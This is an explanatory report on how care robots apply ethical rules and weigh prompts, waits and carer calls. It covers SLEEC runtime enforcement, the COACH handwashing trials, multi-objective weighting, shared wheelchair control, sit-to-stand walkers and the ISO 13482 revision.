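Checking a rule doesn't make a robot follow it. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built software that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is running. Their system, SLEEC@run.time, works alongside the robot's own control software and repeats four steps:

- **Monitor.** It collects sensor readings and turns them into conditions that appear in the rules, such as "the patient is not exercising".
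- **Analyse.** It finds the rules whose conditions hold.
- **Plan.** It works out which actions those rules require, along with any delay or deadline.
- **Execute.** It translates the actions into tasks and passes them to the robot's controller, which carries them out in place of whatever it had planned.

The rules are in a separate model on a server. Someone can upload a new version while the robot is running without changing the rest of its software. A later section discusses who should have the authority to do this. Casadei and colleagues reach a similar result by having a programmer write a version of the task for each exception. The robot switches between the versions as conditions change.

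De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, where it helps patients with diabetes to keep to their diet and exercises. The patients need not be old, but much of the work would be familiar in a care home. One rule covers a patient who stops exercising:

| Condition | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| The patient is not exercising | Shows the next exercise after a minute's rest |
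| Unless they did fewer repetitions than expected | Encourages them |
| Unless the robot has already encouraged them | Asks on its screen how they are and what they would like |
| Unless the exercises have caused physical problems | Suspends the session, tells the patient and alerts a nurse |

Suppose a patient stops after six of ten repetitions. The robot encourages her to do the other four. If she still doesn't continue, it stops encouraging her and asks whether she would like a drink or a longer rest. If she then reports a sore knee, it ends the session and alerts a nurse. The robot responds to a lack of motivation before an injury, which saves the nurse some unnecessary visits. It also gives the patient a say after only one attempt at persuasion.

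### One word with two meanings

This sequence depends on a different meaning of "unless" from the one used in York. Number a rule's exceptions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be their conditions. The robot then acts on exception k, where:

- in Getir Yaman and colleagues' version, k is the highest number for which Cₖ is true
- in De Sanctis and colleagues' version, k is the highest number for which C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₖ are all true

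If no exception qualifies, the robot carries out the default action. In the York version, the robot would call the nurse at once for a sore knee. In the other version, it calls the nurse only if the patient has also done too few repetitions and has already been encouraged. De Sanctis and colleagues intend this delay, and say the robot's ordinary software should handle severe physical problems.

The formula also allows no exception if the patient completes all ten repetitions but hurts her knee on the last one, a consequence they don't discuss. C₁ is false because she hasn't done too few repetitions, so the robot gives her a minute's rest and shows her the next exercise.

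The mealtime rule has the same weakness, which could be more serious there. The robot reminds a patient to eat, or wakes him gently if he is asleep. If he is in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the robot lets him sleep and informs the nurse. Under the last exception, the robot alerts the nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. But the formula applies this exception only if the patient is also in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake and at risk gets a reminder to eat. In the York version, the robot would alert the nurse whether the at-risk patient was awake or in REM sleep.

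A nurse reading the rule could not tell which meaning the software used. Even specialists can mix them up. Casadei and colleagues write that the active exception is the last one whose condition holds, which is the York meaning, but their formula also requires every earlier condition to hold.

### What the tests measured

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts about the nine rules. All four were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules. They generally found the rules clear and correct, and suggested improvements. One proposed a rule for patients who complain of being tired. The robot currently encourages these patients unless they prefer to exercise in silence. The experts could readily find unclear wording, but a nurse or a person with diabetes might have been quicker to ask about low blood sugar in a patient who is awake.

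The team then ran 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions, and the software chose the expected action every time. Because the expected actions came from the same nine rules and the same meaning of "unless", the result is good evidence that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are right. For example, a test in which the robot reminded an awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia to eat would have counted as a success.

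The software was fast enough, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average to respond to a change in conditions and never more than 104. To test it with more rules, the team ran another 5,500 tests on 110 artificial rule sets, the largest with 60 rules of 20 clauses each. The time spent evaluating the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but stayed below 300 milliseconds for about half of the sets. A person waiting for a reminder to eat would not notice such a delay, and a care robot is unlikely to need the 1,200 clauses in the largest set.

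In these tests, De Sanctis and colleagues simulated the robot's perception. A program running on a small wheeled robot supplied the conditions, so the robot did not have to detect whether a patient was in pain, was in REM sleep or had done too few repetitions. They also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, which displayed an exercise and asked for the user's preference. That prototype did not yet implement time limits, so it couldn't apply the rule's one-minute rest.

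The rules don't take carers' workload into account. Four of the nine can alert or inform a nurse, but none depends on whether the nurse is free. Under one rule, the robot calls the nurse if the room is too warm (26°C or more in the software) and the patient refuses to train with the door open. The six principles behind the rules include privacy, dignity and autonomy, but not workload. A team could add a condition such as "unless the nurse is with another patient", but it would then have to decide which alerts can wait.

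### Cases that nobody foresaw

Townsend and colleagues advise rule writers to stop adding exceptions when further changes no longer make a relevant difference, because a rule that covered all possible circumstances would be impossibly long. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the robot to handle cases that nobody considered.

SLEEC@run.time can't detect such cases, because it finds no applicable rule both when all is well and when something has gone wrong that no rule covers. De Sanctis and colleagues define the robot's situation as ethically acceptable when none of its rules applies, assuming that the rules are complete. They acknowledge that a robot with incomplete rules may behave unacceptably.

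The rules can account for differences that somebody foresaw. A patient who likes to exercise in silence gets no encouragement when he says he is tired, because a rule includes that preference. Walking may hurt Marie more on Tuesday than on Monday, and a rule can allow for this if its author thought of pain and the robot can detect it or ask about it. Otherwise the robot will treat both days alike until a person rewrites the rule.

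After a rule is rewritten, someone should repeat the checks before the robot uses it, because a new exception can clash with an old rule, as the ban on calling clashed with the smoke alarm. Calinescu and colleagues list a related unsolved problem, which is how a robot can adjust to preferences that people discover only after it arrives without losing the guarantees from checking its rules beforehand.

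## Weighing a prompt, a wait or a call to a carer under uncertainty

A rule with exceptions relies on conditions that are either true or false, and a robot often can't tell which. Someone who stops halfway through washing their hands may have forgotten the next step, or may be enjoying the warm water. A robot that prompts too early interrupts someone who was managing alone, one that waits too long leaves someone stuck, and one that always calls a carer saves the carer no work. One way to choose is to rate how bad each mistake would be (its loss), estimate how likely it is, and take the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of its possible losses weighted by their probabilities.

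### A price on carer time

The numbers in this example are invented. A person has paused during a task. The probability that they are stuck, rather than just pausing, is p, and w is the value someone has assigned to a carer's time.

| Action | Cost if stuck | Cost if merely pausing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Prompt | 4 | 2 | 2 + 2p |
| Call a carer | w | w + 3 | w + 3 − 3p |

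Prompting someone who is stuck still carries a penalty of 4 because the prompt may not work, and prompting someone who isn't stuck carries a penalty of 2 because it is a nuisance. A carer can always solve the problem, so the penalty for a call covers only the carer's time, plus 3 for embarrassment if the person didn't need help.

Waiting has the lowest expected loss while p is below 0.25, where 10p equals 2 + 2p. Above that, the robot prompts until p exceeds (w + 1)/5, when calling a carer has the lower expected loss. This second threshold is 0.6 when w = 2 and 0.8 when w = 3. When w = 4, it reaches 1, so the robot never needs to call, even when it is certain that the person is stuck.

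A manager who raised w from 2 to 4 to spare busy staff would probably expect fewer calls, but the robot would stop calling altogether. It would give no warning of this and would go on prompting, so the drop in calls would look like the improvement the manager wanted.

### Revising the estimate

The robot can also watch for a while and revise p. Suppose that a stuck person stays still for ten seconds 90% of the time, and a person who is merely pausing does so 30% of the time. If p starts at 0.2, the robot waits. After ten seconds without movement, p rises to:

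(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

The robot now prompts. If nothing happens and the same percentages still apply, p rises to 0.69 after 20 seconds and 0.87 after 30. A robot with w = 2 therefore calls a carer after 20 seconds, one with w = 3 calls after 30, and one with w = 4 keeps prompting indefinitely.

The general version of this calculation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the robot's action, not on earlier history. "Partially observable" means that the robot gets clues about the situation rather than seeing it directly. The model has these parts:

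- **States**, s: the situations that might be real, such as "stuck" or "pausing".
- **Actions**, a: what the robot can do. Pr(t | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state t.
- **Observations**, o: the clues, such as "hands not moving". Pr(o | t) is the probability of a clue in state t.
- **Belief**, b(s): the probability the robot currently gives to each state. In the example, this is just p and 1 − p.
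- **Costs**, C(s, a): how bad it is to take action a in state s. Many papers use rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed.

After each action and observation, the robot computes a new belief b′, where k is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1:

b′(t) = k × Pr(o | t) × Σₛ Pr(t | s, a) b(s)

It then chooses the action that achieves the minimum in:

V(b) = minₐ [ Σₛ b(s) C(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

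The first sum is the expected cost now, as in the table. The second is the expected cost of everything that follows, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. Including these later costs gives the robot a reason to gather information. A gentle question may be worth asking even if the person probably doesn't need it, because the reply shows whether they do. The resulting plan, called a policy, assigns an action to every belief.

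### COACH at the sink

In 2007, people with dementia tried COACH, a system that guided them through washing their hands. This was the third version of a design that a Toronto team had been developing for years. It was not a robot in the usual sense, as it consisted of a camera over the sink, a computer, a screen and speakers, but it had to make the same choice between waiting, prompting and calling a carer.

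*Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2010) describes how COACH worked. A camera tracked the positions of the person's hands and towel, and the software used them to update its estimates of which step the person had reached, how aware they were and what sort of prompt they responded to. In one session, a woman rinsed her hands without using soap. COACH gave a short spoken prompt after 31 seconds and a video demonstration after 49, then called the carer after about 70. The carer pointed at the soap, and the woman used it.

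The rewards and penalties reflected a view of good care. Finishing the task earned a large reward. More detailed prompts carried larger penalties because they could make a person feel less independent, and the penalty for any prompt was larger if the person was aware of what they were doing. Calling a carer carried a large penalty if the person was aware or responsive.

The numbers in an earlier version show how much depends on such settings. Boger, Poupart and colleagues (2005), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, gave 300 points for clean hands and 3 for each new step, and subtracted 4, 5 or 7 for a prompt, depending on its detail. They subtracted 1,000 for calling a carer, so that the software would never do it. This made sense for their study because 30 professional carers were going to rate videos of an actor being prompted, without being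 told that a computer had chosen some of the prompts, and a call for help would have given this away. In a real bathroom, the same setting would have left people without help, as w = 4 does in the example.

#### What the trial found

Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, tested the third version of COACH with six residents of a Toronto care home. Each resident had one handwashing session every weekday for eight weeks. The team alternated blocks of ten sessions without COACH and blocks of ten with it, to check whether any improvement disappeared when they switched it off. In sessions without COACH, a carer helped as she normally would. In the others, she watched from the hallway and stepped in when COACH called her or when she thought the resident needed her.

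| Participant | Steps done without a carer's help, of 5 (without → with COACH) | Carer interactions per session (without → with COACH) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 88, severe dementia | 0.38 → 1.33 | 15.19 → 15.56 |
| Woman, 73 | 4.95 → 5.00 | 0.11 → 0.00 |
| Woman, 92 | 4.10 → 5.00 | 1.95 → 0.00 |
| Man, 81 | 3.60 → 4.53 | 4.10 → 1.33 |
| Woman, 87 | 5.00 → 5.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 |
| Woman, 89 | 4.57 → 5.00 | 2.05 → 1.94 |

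For the five people with moderate dementia, the average number of steps done without a carer rose from 4.4 to 4.9, and carer interactions fell from 1.7 to 0.6 per session. Two people accounted for over 90% of that reduction, and two others had already needed almost no help. The 89-year-old kept skipping the soap and told COACH "No thank you, I don't want to", but she used soap when a carer asked. Her perfect score for unaided steps is hard to reconcile with her skipping the soap.

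It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the prompts. COACH gave 147 correct prompts, and only 30 of them led the person to complete the step. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH's waiting helped, because people sometimes carried on by themselves after a pause longer than most carers would tolerate. If so, a carer who waited longer before helping might have achieved some of the same effect, but the trial didn't test this. The trial also didn't show that COACH saved carers time, since a carer still brought each person to the sink and watched throughout.

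COACH also gave 152 prompts that nobody needed, slightly more than the number of correct ones. In 59 cases, it told people to use the soap after they had finished washing. The designers had made its estimate of the task's state drift slowly from "finished" back to "not washed", so that it could recover from wrongly registering the task as complete. It therefore told people who took a long time to dry their hands to start again. One woman told it to shut up. Missed prompts were much rarer (18) and seemed to frustrate people less, even though they often ended with a call to the carer.

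The POMDP calculation may not have been necessary. In Hoey and colleagues' simulations, the POMDP policy scored 4.8 on average, not significantly better than the 4.6 scored by a simple policy with hand-set thresholds. Doing nothing scored 0.5, and calling a carer every time scored −105. Constant calling scored far worse than doing nothing even for simulated people who were never aware of what they were doing and never responded to prompts. The scores depend on penalties the designers chose, so they are evidence of how heavily the designers penalised using carers' time rather than of what would be best for such a person.

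### Newer systems for people with dementia

The Toronto team planned larger trials in people's homes from 2009. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, a later systematic review of support for people with dementia, found only three articles on handwashing and none on bathing or showering. In *Technical Framework for a Care Robot*, Begum, Ghattas and colleagues (2025) write that tools exist for the separate parts of the problem, but no integrated system yet exists for making such decisions in people's homes.

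One newer approach uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns how to act by trial and error. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to help a simulated person with dementia do their shopping. A language model played the person, who could be forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged. The robot could do nothing, encourage the person, hint with a question or give an instruction.

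| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Person completes a step | +50 |
| Person completes the whole task | +20 |
| Robot gives up on a step | −10 |
| Person is angry | −5 |
| Person is forgetful, confused or disengaged | −1 each |
| Step completed after an instruction | −5 |
| Step completed after a hint | −3 |
| Step completed after encouragement | −1 |
| Another attempt, or more time | −1 each |

Yuan and colleagues wanted the robot to give as little help as possible, but the final policy gives a hint even when nothing is wrong. In the simulator, a person with no problems has about a 37% chance of still having none at the next moment if the robot does nothing, and 76% if it gives a hint (treating the four problems as independent). With 50 points at stake, a penalty of 3 for giving a hint is too small to make doing nothing the better choice. The penalty also applies only if the step succeeds. Yang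 et al. (2026) use the term "robot-mediated paternalism" for unwanted help that rests on assumptions about what a person needs, and this policy would produce a good deal of it.

The robot can't call a carer. After five failed attempts, it moves on to the next step. Leaving the call off the list of actions has the same effect as setting the penalty for calling too high, though anyone who reads the list can see the omission.

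*Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a real robot that is meant to progress from a spoken reminder to pointing, and then to leading the person to their medicine. A language model handles the conversation, guided by written instructions rather than a table of costs, so a carer has no numbers to inspect. Twelve healthy adults found a hidden pill bottle in 29.7 seconds on average when the robot led them there, compared with 91.8 seconds when they searched by themselves and could ask it for advice. This is a useful check that the robot can find the bottle, but the study didn't test whether it can tell how much help someone needs, and none of the participants had dementia.

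### Choosing a route and an order of tasks

The ALMI project, whose conflicting fall and smoke rules were described in the previous section, applied similar reasoning to moving around a home. Its planning method was published in March 2026 as *Adaptive planning for assistive-care robotic missions*. In *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, Stefanakos (2026) explains that the software treats the home as a network of places joined by paths. Each path has a length, a level of risk and a probability that the robot will travel it successfully.

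The planner looks for both the shortest route and the safest, meaning the one most likely to succeed. In a hypothetical case, a robot carrying pasta to the kitchen could take a direct 6-metre route with a 90% chance of success, or a 10-metre detour made up of two stretches with a 99% chance each, which gives about 98% overall (0.99 × 0.99). The planner also works out the best order for the tasks. Before the robot sets off, checking software calculates how likely each candidate plan is to succeed.

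The software predicts where the person is heading and assigns a higher risk to nearby paths. In simulations and in tests with a TIAGo robot in a home-like setting, it chose efficient routes when the person's movements were predictable and longer, safer ones when they were not. If no route was safe enough, the robot paused until the situation became clearer. Its sensors could still prevent a collision if the prediction was wrong.

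The robot can also ask the person to move, for example by saying "please move to the left". For someone who walks with difficulty, this may be the most demanding part of the plan, but none of the three properties of a path includes that effort. The team had recognised this problem in an earlier report on work in progress, *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (2022), which proposed that a future version should reorder the robot's remaining tasks instead of asking people to move.

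### Computing a set of compromises and picking one

COACH's policy took 42 hours to compute on the hardware of the time. The software could then look up actions instantly, but a carer who wanted to change the penalty for calling them would have had to wait for a new policy. Multi-objective methods avoid this wait by computing many policies in advance and leaving the choice between them until run time.

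They keep the drawbacks separate instead of adding them up at the start. In this invented example, five policies for the same resident differ in how long she is stuck without help each week and how much carer time they use.

| Policy | Minutes stuck | Minutes of carer time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 25 |
| C | 22 | 55 |
| D | 10 | 70 |
| E | 40 | 40 |

B is better than E on both counts, so it "dominates" E, and nobody should choose E. The other four options form the Pareto frontier, the set of best compromises, where improving one result makes another worse. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses this idea to balance safety, time and energy in trucks.

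To find such policies, software typically solves the problem repeatedly with different weights. Suppose it minimises minutes stuck plus λ times minutes of carer time. Policy D is best when λ is below 0.44, B is best between 0.44 and 2, and A is best above 2. The home could then offer staff a slider for λ. Moving it slightly past 0.44 would cut carer time from 70 minutes to 25 but triple the time the resident spends stuck. No position of the slider would select C, although some homes might prefer it.

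Recent methods train a single network to cover all the weightings. *PCHC* (2026), on humanoid robots that walk and get up after falling, gives the network randomly chosen weightings during training, along with the robot's sensor readings. Users can then change the robot's behaviour by changing the weighting, without retraining, and the network did about as well as networks each trained for a single weighting. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trains a network that generates a separate policy for any weighting. Computing time is also less of an obstacle than it was for COACH, as *MO-Playground* (2026) approximated the best compromises among six objectives for a simulated humanoid in about two hours.

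These methods suit care in principle. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that the trade-off people want is hard to predict and can change over time, which applies to a resident as well as to a robot running low on battery. But while a walking robot can learn by falling thousands of times in a simulator, a care robot would need a simulator that reproduced how people with dementia respond to prompts, and Yuan and colleagues had to use assumed probabilities in theirs.

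### Where the weights come from

A designer can film people washing their hands and count how often they respond to a prompt, but the footage doesn't show how heavily to penalise a prompt. Boger and colleagues make this point, and they found that carers had difficulty putting numbers on such penalties but often "recognize a good policy when they see it". They proposed showing carers the robot's behaviour and adjusting the penalties until the carers approved. Four years later, the team was still setting the penalties by hand. The weights in Landuyt's corridor robot came from older code.

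Software can also infer the objectives from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, as *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. People then don't have to invent numbers, but their choices must be consistent, as the Andersons' sorting of actions also required. The answers would still depend on whom the designers asked.

The weight given to carers' time is the easiest to base on evidence. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024), on robots that feed people, estimates how much work each of the robot's questions creates. In its study, a simulated robot asked participants easy or hard questions every one or two minutes while they did nothing else, added numbers or transcribed a video. A robot that used these estimates could ask for help more readily when a carer was free. The SLEEC rules in the exercise study could not make this adjustment.

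However, if w rises with how busy the staff are, it may pass 4 on the busiest nights. The robot would then stop calling when carers were least likely to notice a problem themselves.

### Dignity, minutes and limits

Adding up costs assumes that every cost can be exchanged for every other. In the first example, an unnecessary and embarrassing visit has a cost of 3. If w = 2 stands for five minutes of a carer's time, the embarrassment is equivalent to seven and a half minutes. Many people would say that dignity can't be measured in minutes. The practical objection is that, when costs are added, enough saved minutes can justify any indignity, including leaving someone on the toilet until the end of a shift.

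The best defence of the sum is that care homes already make such trade-offs. A home with one carer on at night has decided how long residents may wait, whether or not anyone wrote it down. People can at least read and challenge a number. But that helps only if they understand its effect, and someone looking at w = 4 would have to do the algebra to discover that it rules out calls.

A better answer is to keep some things out of the sum. The robot then minimises its expected cost only among policies that respect certain limits, for example:

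probability that a stuck person waits more than five minutes for help ≤ 1%

SLEEC rules could serve as such limits. For example, one could require a call after two unanswered prompts, whatever the value of w. In the table of policies, a limit of 25 minutes stuck per week would leave C and D. The robot would then choose C because it uses less carer time, although no weighting alone would select it. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) combines the two approaches in this way, searching for the best compromises among plans that meet formal requirements on probability.

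With KnowNo, a method described in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), the robot asks for help whenever more than one next step remains plausible. The method does not put a value on human time, so it could make heavy demands on a carer whose residents are often hard to interpret. Its guarantee holds only for situations like those used to calibrate it.

Someone still has to make the difficult choice of numbers for the limits, such as the five minutes and the 1%. Some limits may also be impossible to meet. If two carers are looking after 40 people, there may be no policy that gets help to everyone in time, and the robot should report this rather than quietly relax the limit. A limit on probability also depends on the robot's belief being accurate. COACH's belief drifted from "finished" to "not washed", which was annoying. If a robot's belief drifted the other way, it would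 calculate that every limit was met while someone still stood at the sink with soap on their hands.

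## Sharing control of movement and physical help

A powered wheelchair rolling towards a door frame, or a machine holding a person in its arms, can't wait ten seconds for more evidence the way a robot deciding whether to prompt someone can. Its software balances independence against safety many times a second, each time it sends a command to the motors.

Many older people currently have to choose between autonomy and safety. In *Wheelchair as a nexus*, a study of older stroke survivors in China, a nursing home resident worries about losing control of an electric wheelchair. A manual one feels safer to him, but he needs a carer's help every time he uses it. Shared control, in which the person and the machine both steer the same movement, is meant to offer a middle option.

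### Blending two commands

The simplest method is a weighted average:

final command = a × person's command + (1 − a) × machine's command

The person's share of control, a, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a woman steers her wheelchair straight at a table, and the controller would turn it 40 degrees to the right. The chair turns 10 degrees if a = 0.75 and 30 degrees if a = 0.25. If clearing the table takes a 20-degree turn, she hits it when a = 0.75, even though she has most of the control.

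Blending the user's steering command with the robot's can also be worse than following either one. If the user steers 30 degrees left to avoid a pillar and the robot steers 30 degrees right, an equal blend takes the user straight into the pillar.

Some systems adjust how much control the person has as they drive. Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, describe one by Urdiales and colleagues that weights the person's and the wheelchair's commands by how safely, smoothly and directly each has been steering. In a test with 30 hospital patients, it evened out large differences in driving ability. The drawback is that someone who drives worse than usual one morning loses some control when they may already feel unsure of themselves, and gets less practice.

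Whether a smaller share of control helps the user depends on what the user needs and wants. *CoNav Chair* (2025) found that 21 healthy people used the joystick only about a quarter as much under shared control as under manual control, and counts this as a lighter burden. That is true for someone whose hands tire quickly, but for someone who wants to drive, the same reduction means the machine has taken over something they wanted to do themselves.

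### A filter that acts only near danger

A safety filter leaves the person's command alone unless it would lead to a collision or a fall. It then substitutes the safe command closest to what the person wanted. One way to build such a filter, called a control barrier function, limits how fast the gap to a hazard may shrink. For a chair approaching a wall, a simple version is:

maximum speed towards the wall = k × (distance − margin)

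With k set to 1 per second and a margin of 0.3 metres, the speed limit is 1 metre per second at 1.3 metres from the wall, 0.3 metres per second at 0.6 metres, and zero at 0.3 metres. The limit would not slow someone driving at 0.3 metres per second until they were 0.6 metres from the wall, and they could still turn or back away after the chair had stopped.

Blending therefore takes some control all the time, even in an empty room, while a filter takes none until danger is close, and then the user can't overrule it. Designers can also combine the two. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested the combination with people operating a robot remotely. The filter alone produced the fewest collisions. The operators were split between preferring no help and preferring blending with the filter, and their opinions of blending alone were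 mixed. The filter still allowed brief breaches of its limits because the software updates in steps rather than continuously. The operators weren't riding in the robot, so the study is weak evidence about wheelchairs.

### Wheelchair trials in care homes

*Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Viswanathan, Little and colleagues, 2011) describes a test of a filter with six care home residents. When a camera detected an obstacle, the system stopped the wheelchair before it hit the obstacle and prevented it from moving any closer. The system also gave spoken directions, using the same kind of planning under uncertainty as COACH. The designers again set the penalty for calling a carer so high that the software would avoid it. Each resident drove through a maze of foam walls eight times with the system and eight times without it, at no more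 than 0.25 metres per second.

| Resident | Frontal collisions per run (without → with) | Metres driven per run (without → with) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 97, severe visual impairment | 8.00 → 1.38 | 18.2 → 11.3 |
| Man, 71 | 1.13 → 0.00 | 11.3 → 11.3 |
| Man, 66 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 13.9 → 11.3 |
| Woman, 86 | 0.25 → 0.13 | 11.7 → 11.3 |
| Woman, 91 | 0.50 → 0.13 | 18.9 → 11.9 |
| Woman, 80 | 3.13 → 0.25 | 11.3 → 11.3 |

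Everyone had fewer collisions when using the system, but two women accounted for over 80% of the reduction. Those who had rarely hit anything gained little and still had to put up with the chair stopping. One complained that it was "not going where I'm telling it to go". The foam may also have exaggerated the benefit, since people have less reason to avoid a wall that can't hurt them.

The machine was sometimes wrong too. When it directed the 97-year-old towards an obstacle outside the camera's view, she said "no sense!" and rightly ignored it. She could not have done this in a fully automatic chair.

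Viswanathan and Zambalde's later study compared three levels of wheelchair control. The ten participants, aged 62 to 98, lived in three care homes in British Columbia and had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Five had already been refused a powered wheelchair. Without a chair that sometimes intervened, these five would realistically have had no powered chair, so a safety feature could increase their independence.

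- **Basic safety.** The chair slowed within 60 centimetres of an obstacle and stopped at 30. The resident had to find the way round.
- **Steering correction.** The chair turned away from the obstacle by itself, usually without slowing down, while the resident kept control of the speed.
- **Automatic.** The chair drove the whole route, and the resident could only stop it.

A researcher with a games controller stood in for the software. The team explained this before each session, but several residents still seemed to believe that the chair was acting on its own. Each resident tried every mode three times in each of five tasks, such as entering an elevator or parking under a table, and then ranked the modes.

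| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering correction or basic safety | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| Steering correction or automatic | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Automatic or basic safety | 52% | 36% | 12% |

Steering correction's lead over both other modes was statistically significant. But the percentages come from 50 rankings by only ten people, and a skilled human operator probably corrected their steering better than a real machine would have. The study can't show how many collisions each mode would prevent.

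The residents' reasons are more useful than the percentages. In the hallway, half preferred automatic driving to steering correction and a fifth preferred steering correction, perhaps because they made such trips often. At the table, some waved their hands or shouted for the automatic chair to stop, although it was moving very slowly. One woman who often fell asleep in automatic mode worried that she would forget how to drive. No single setting would have suited a man with Parkinson's disease for a whole day, because he wanted the chair to take over when his symptoms made moving difficult but wanted to drive himself at other times.

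Viswanathan and colleagues suggest testing a wheelchair that steers itself only while the person pushes the joystick, and stops when they let go. This could suit someone who can't steer reliably but knows when they want to move. It separates deciding when to move from steering, which a single value of *a* does not do.

### Walkers that lift

A walking aid can share physical effort as well as steering. *Robotic Rollator Assistance for Sit-to-Stand Transfers in Older Adults with Mobility Challenges* (Mahdi, Buchner and colleagues, 2026) tested SkyWalker, whose motorised handles rise to help someone out of a chair. Six patients aged 70 to 84 at a German geriatric hospital tried to stand five times under each of three conditions. A seventh withdrew during practice because she couldn't stand up.

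| Condition | Successful stands, of 30 | Average effort (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wheeled walker | 30 | 2.3 |
| SkyWalker, straight path | 27 | 1.5 |
| SkyWalker, S-shaped path | 21 | 2.5 |

The differences were not statistically significant, and the robot didn't help anyone stand who couldn't already do so with an ordinary walker. The shape of the path may still matter a lot. One woman managed all five stands with the straight path and none with the S-shaped one, while the woman with the poorest physical function succeeded every time. Staff would have had trouble using a mobility score to predict which path would suit each person.

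SkyWalker didn't really share control, because its handles followed a set path in three seconds whatever the patient did. A patient who couldn't keep up had to let go, sit down or ask it to stop. A more responsive design would make the handles behave like a spring:

helping force = stiffness × distance the person is behind the path

If the robot's stiffness were set to 300 newtons per metre, someone 10 centimetres behind the target position would get 30 newtons of help, roughly the force needed to hold up 3 kilograms. Someone who kept up would get none. Lowering the stiffness leaves more of the work to the person's legs, so a therapist could reduce it as the person grew stronger and raise it on a bad day.

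Some useful changes to a walker don't involve sharing control or require the machine to judge what the user intends. In the randomised trial reported in *A Smart Wheeled Walker With Integrated Physiological Monitoring to Improve Mobility*, older people used 0.36 extra heartbeats per metre with a smart walker and 0.69 with a standard one. The researchers attribute the difference partly to adjustable height, which lets people hold their arms at a better angle.

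### What should stay fixed

People in a home should be able to change how much help they get, but not remove the limits that prevent serious injury. These include the greatest force a robot may apply, its top speed near people, and the conditions under which it cuts power. SkyWalker had mechanical stops at the ends of its travel, software limits on movement, fuses that cut power to the motors if they drew too much current, and an emergency button for the operator. Neither a resident who wants to stand up faster nor a carer in a hurry should be able to switch any of these off. The three-second lift was also fixed, but its duration could reasonably vary within a safe maximum speed.

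Designers can fix the speed at which the chair may touch something, but the distance it keeps from obstacles has to depend on the task. A chair that always stopped 30 centimetres from an obstacle could never park under a dining table, so Viswanathan and Zambalde's team let it creep closer when parking was the goal.

A limit can also be unsafe if the evidence for it comes from people unlike those who will use the robot. *Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception* recommends that automatic wheelchairs travel indoors at about 5 kilometres per hour and brake at 0.4 to 0.6 metres per second squared. This recommendation is based on 20 able-bodied people in their twenties. Braking at 0.5 metres per second squared, the chair needs almost 2 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 9 centimetres from the 0.3 metres per second used in British Columbia.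 A care home might do better to start with the slower speed and let individual residents go faster, up to a fixed maximum.

#### The safety standard and EU law

The main international safety standard for these robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has reached the final draft stage and covers personal and commercial service robots, including the conditions for physical contact with people. The draft entered formal approval in July 2025, according to its iTeh Standards catalogue entry. It was still unpublished in June 2026.

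The revision has large gaps in its coverage of the machines in this section. It excludes medical applications, which could rule out a walker or wheelchair sold as a medical device. The 2024 European draft also has no requirements for transporting people with service robots, according to its scope, reproduced in German in iTeh Standards' *Robotics*. If the final text keeps that exclusion, a manufacturer couldn't rely on the standard alone to show that a robot can safely carry someone from bed to chair.

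In the EU, the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from January 2027. ISS, Serbia's standards body, links the draft standard to both laws, but an unpublished draft can't be a harmonised standard. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal and that manufacturers can use as evidence of meeting the law's requirements. Even a published standard could set requirements for safe contact without settling whether a resident should be lifted or helped to stand.

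### AIREC lifts a mannequin

In November 2026, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues reported in *Into My Arms* that the robot AIREC had moved a mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair with nobody helping during the transfer. They believe this was a first for a humanoid robot. AIREC has two arms, a wheeled base and 35 movable joints. It learned by trial and error in simulation, in about an hour on one graphics card.

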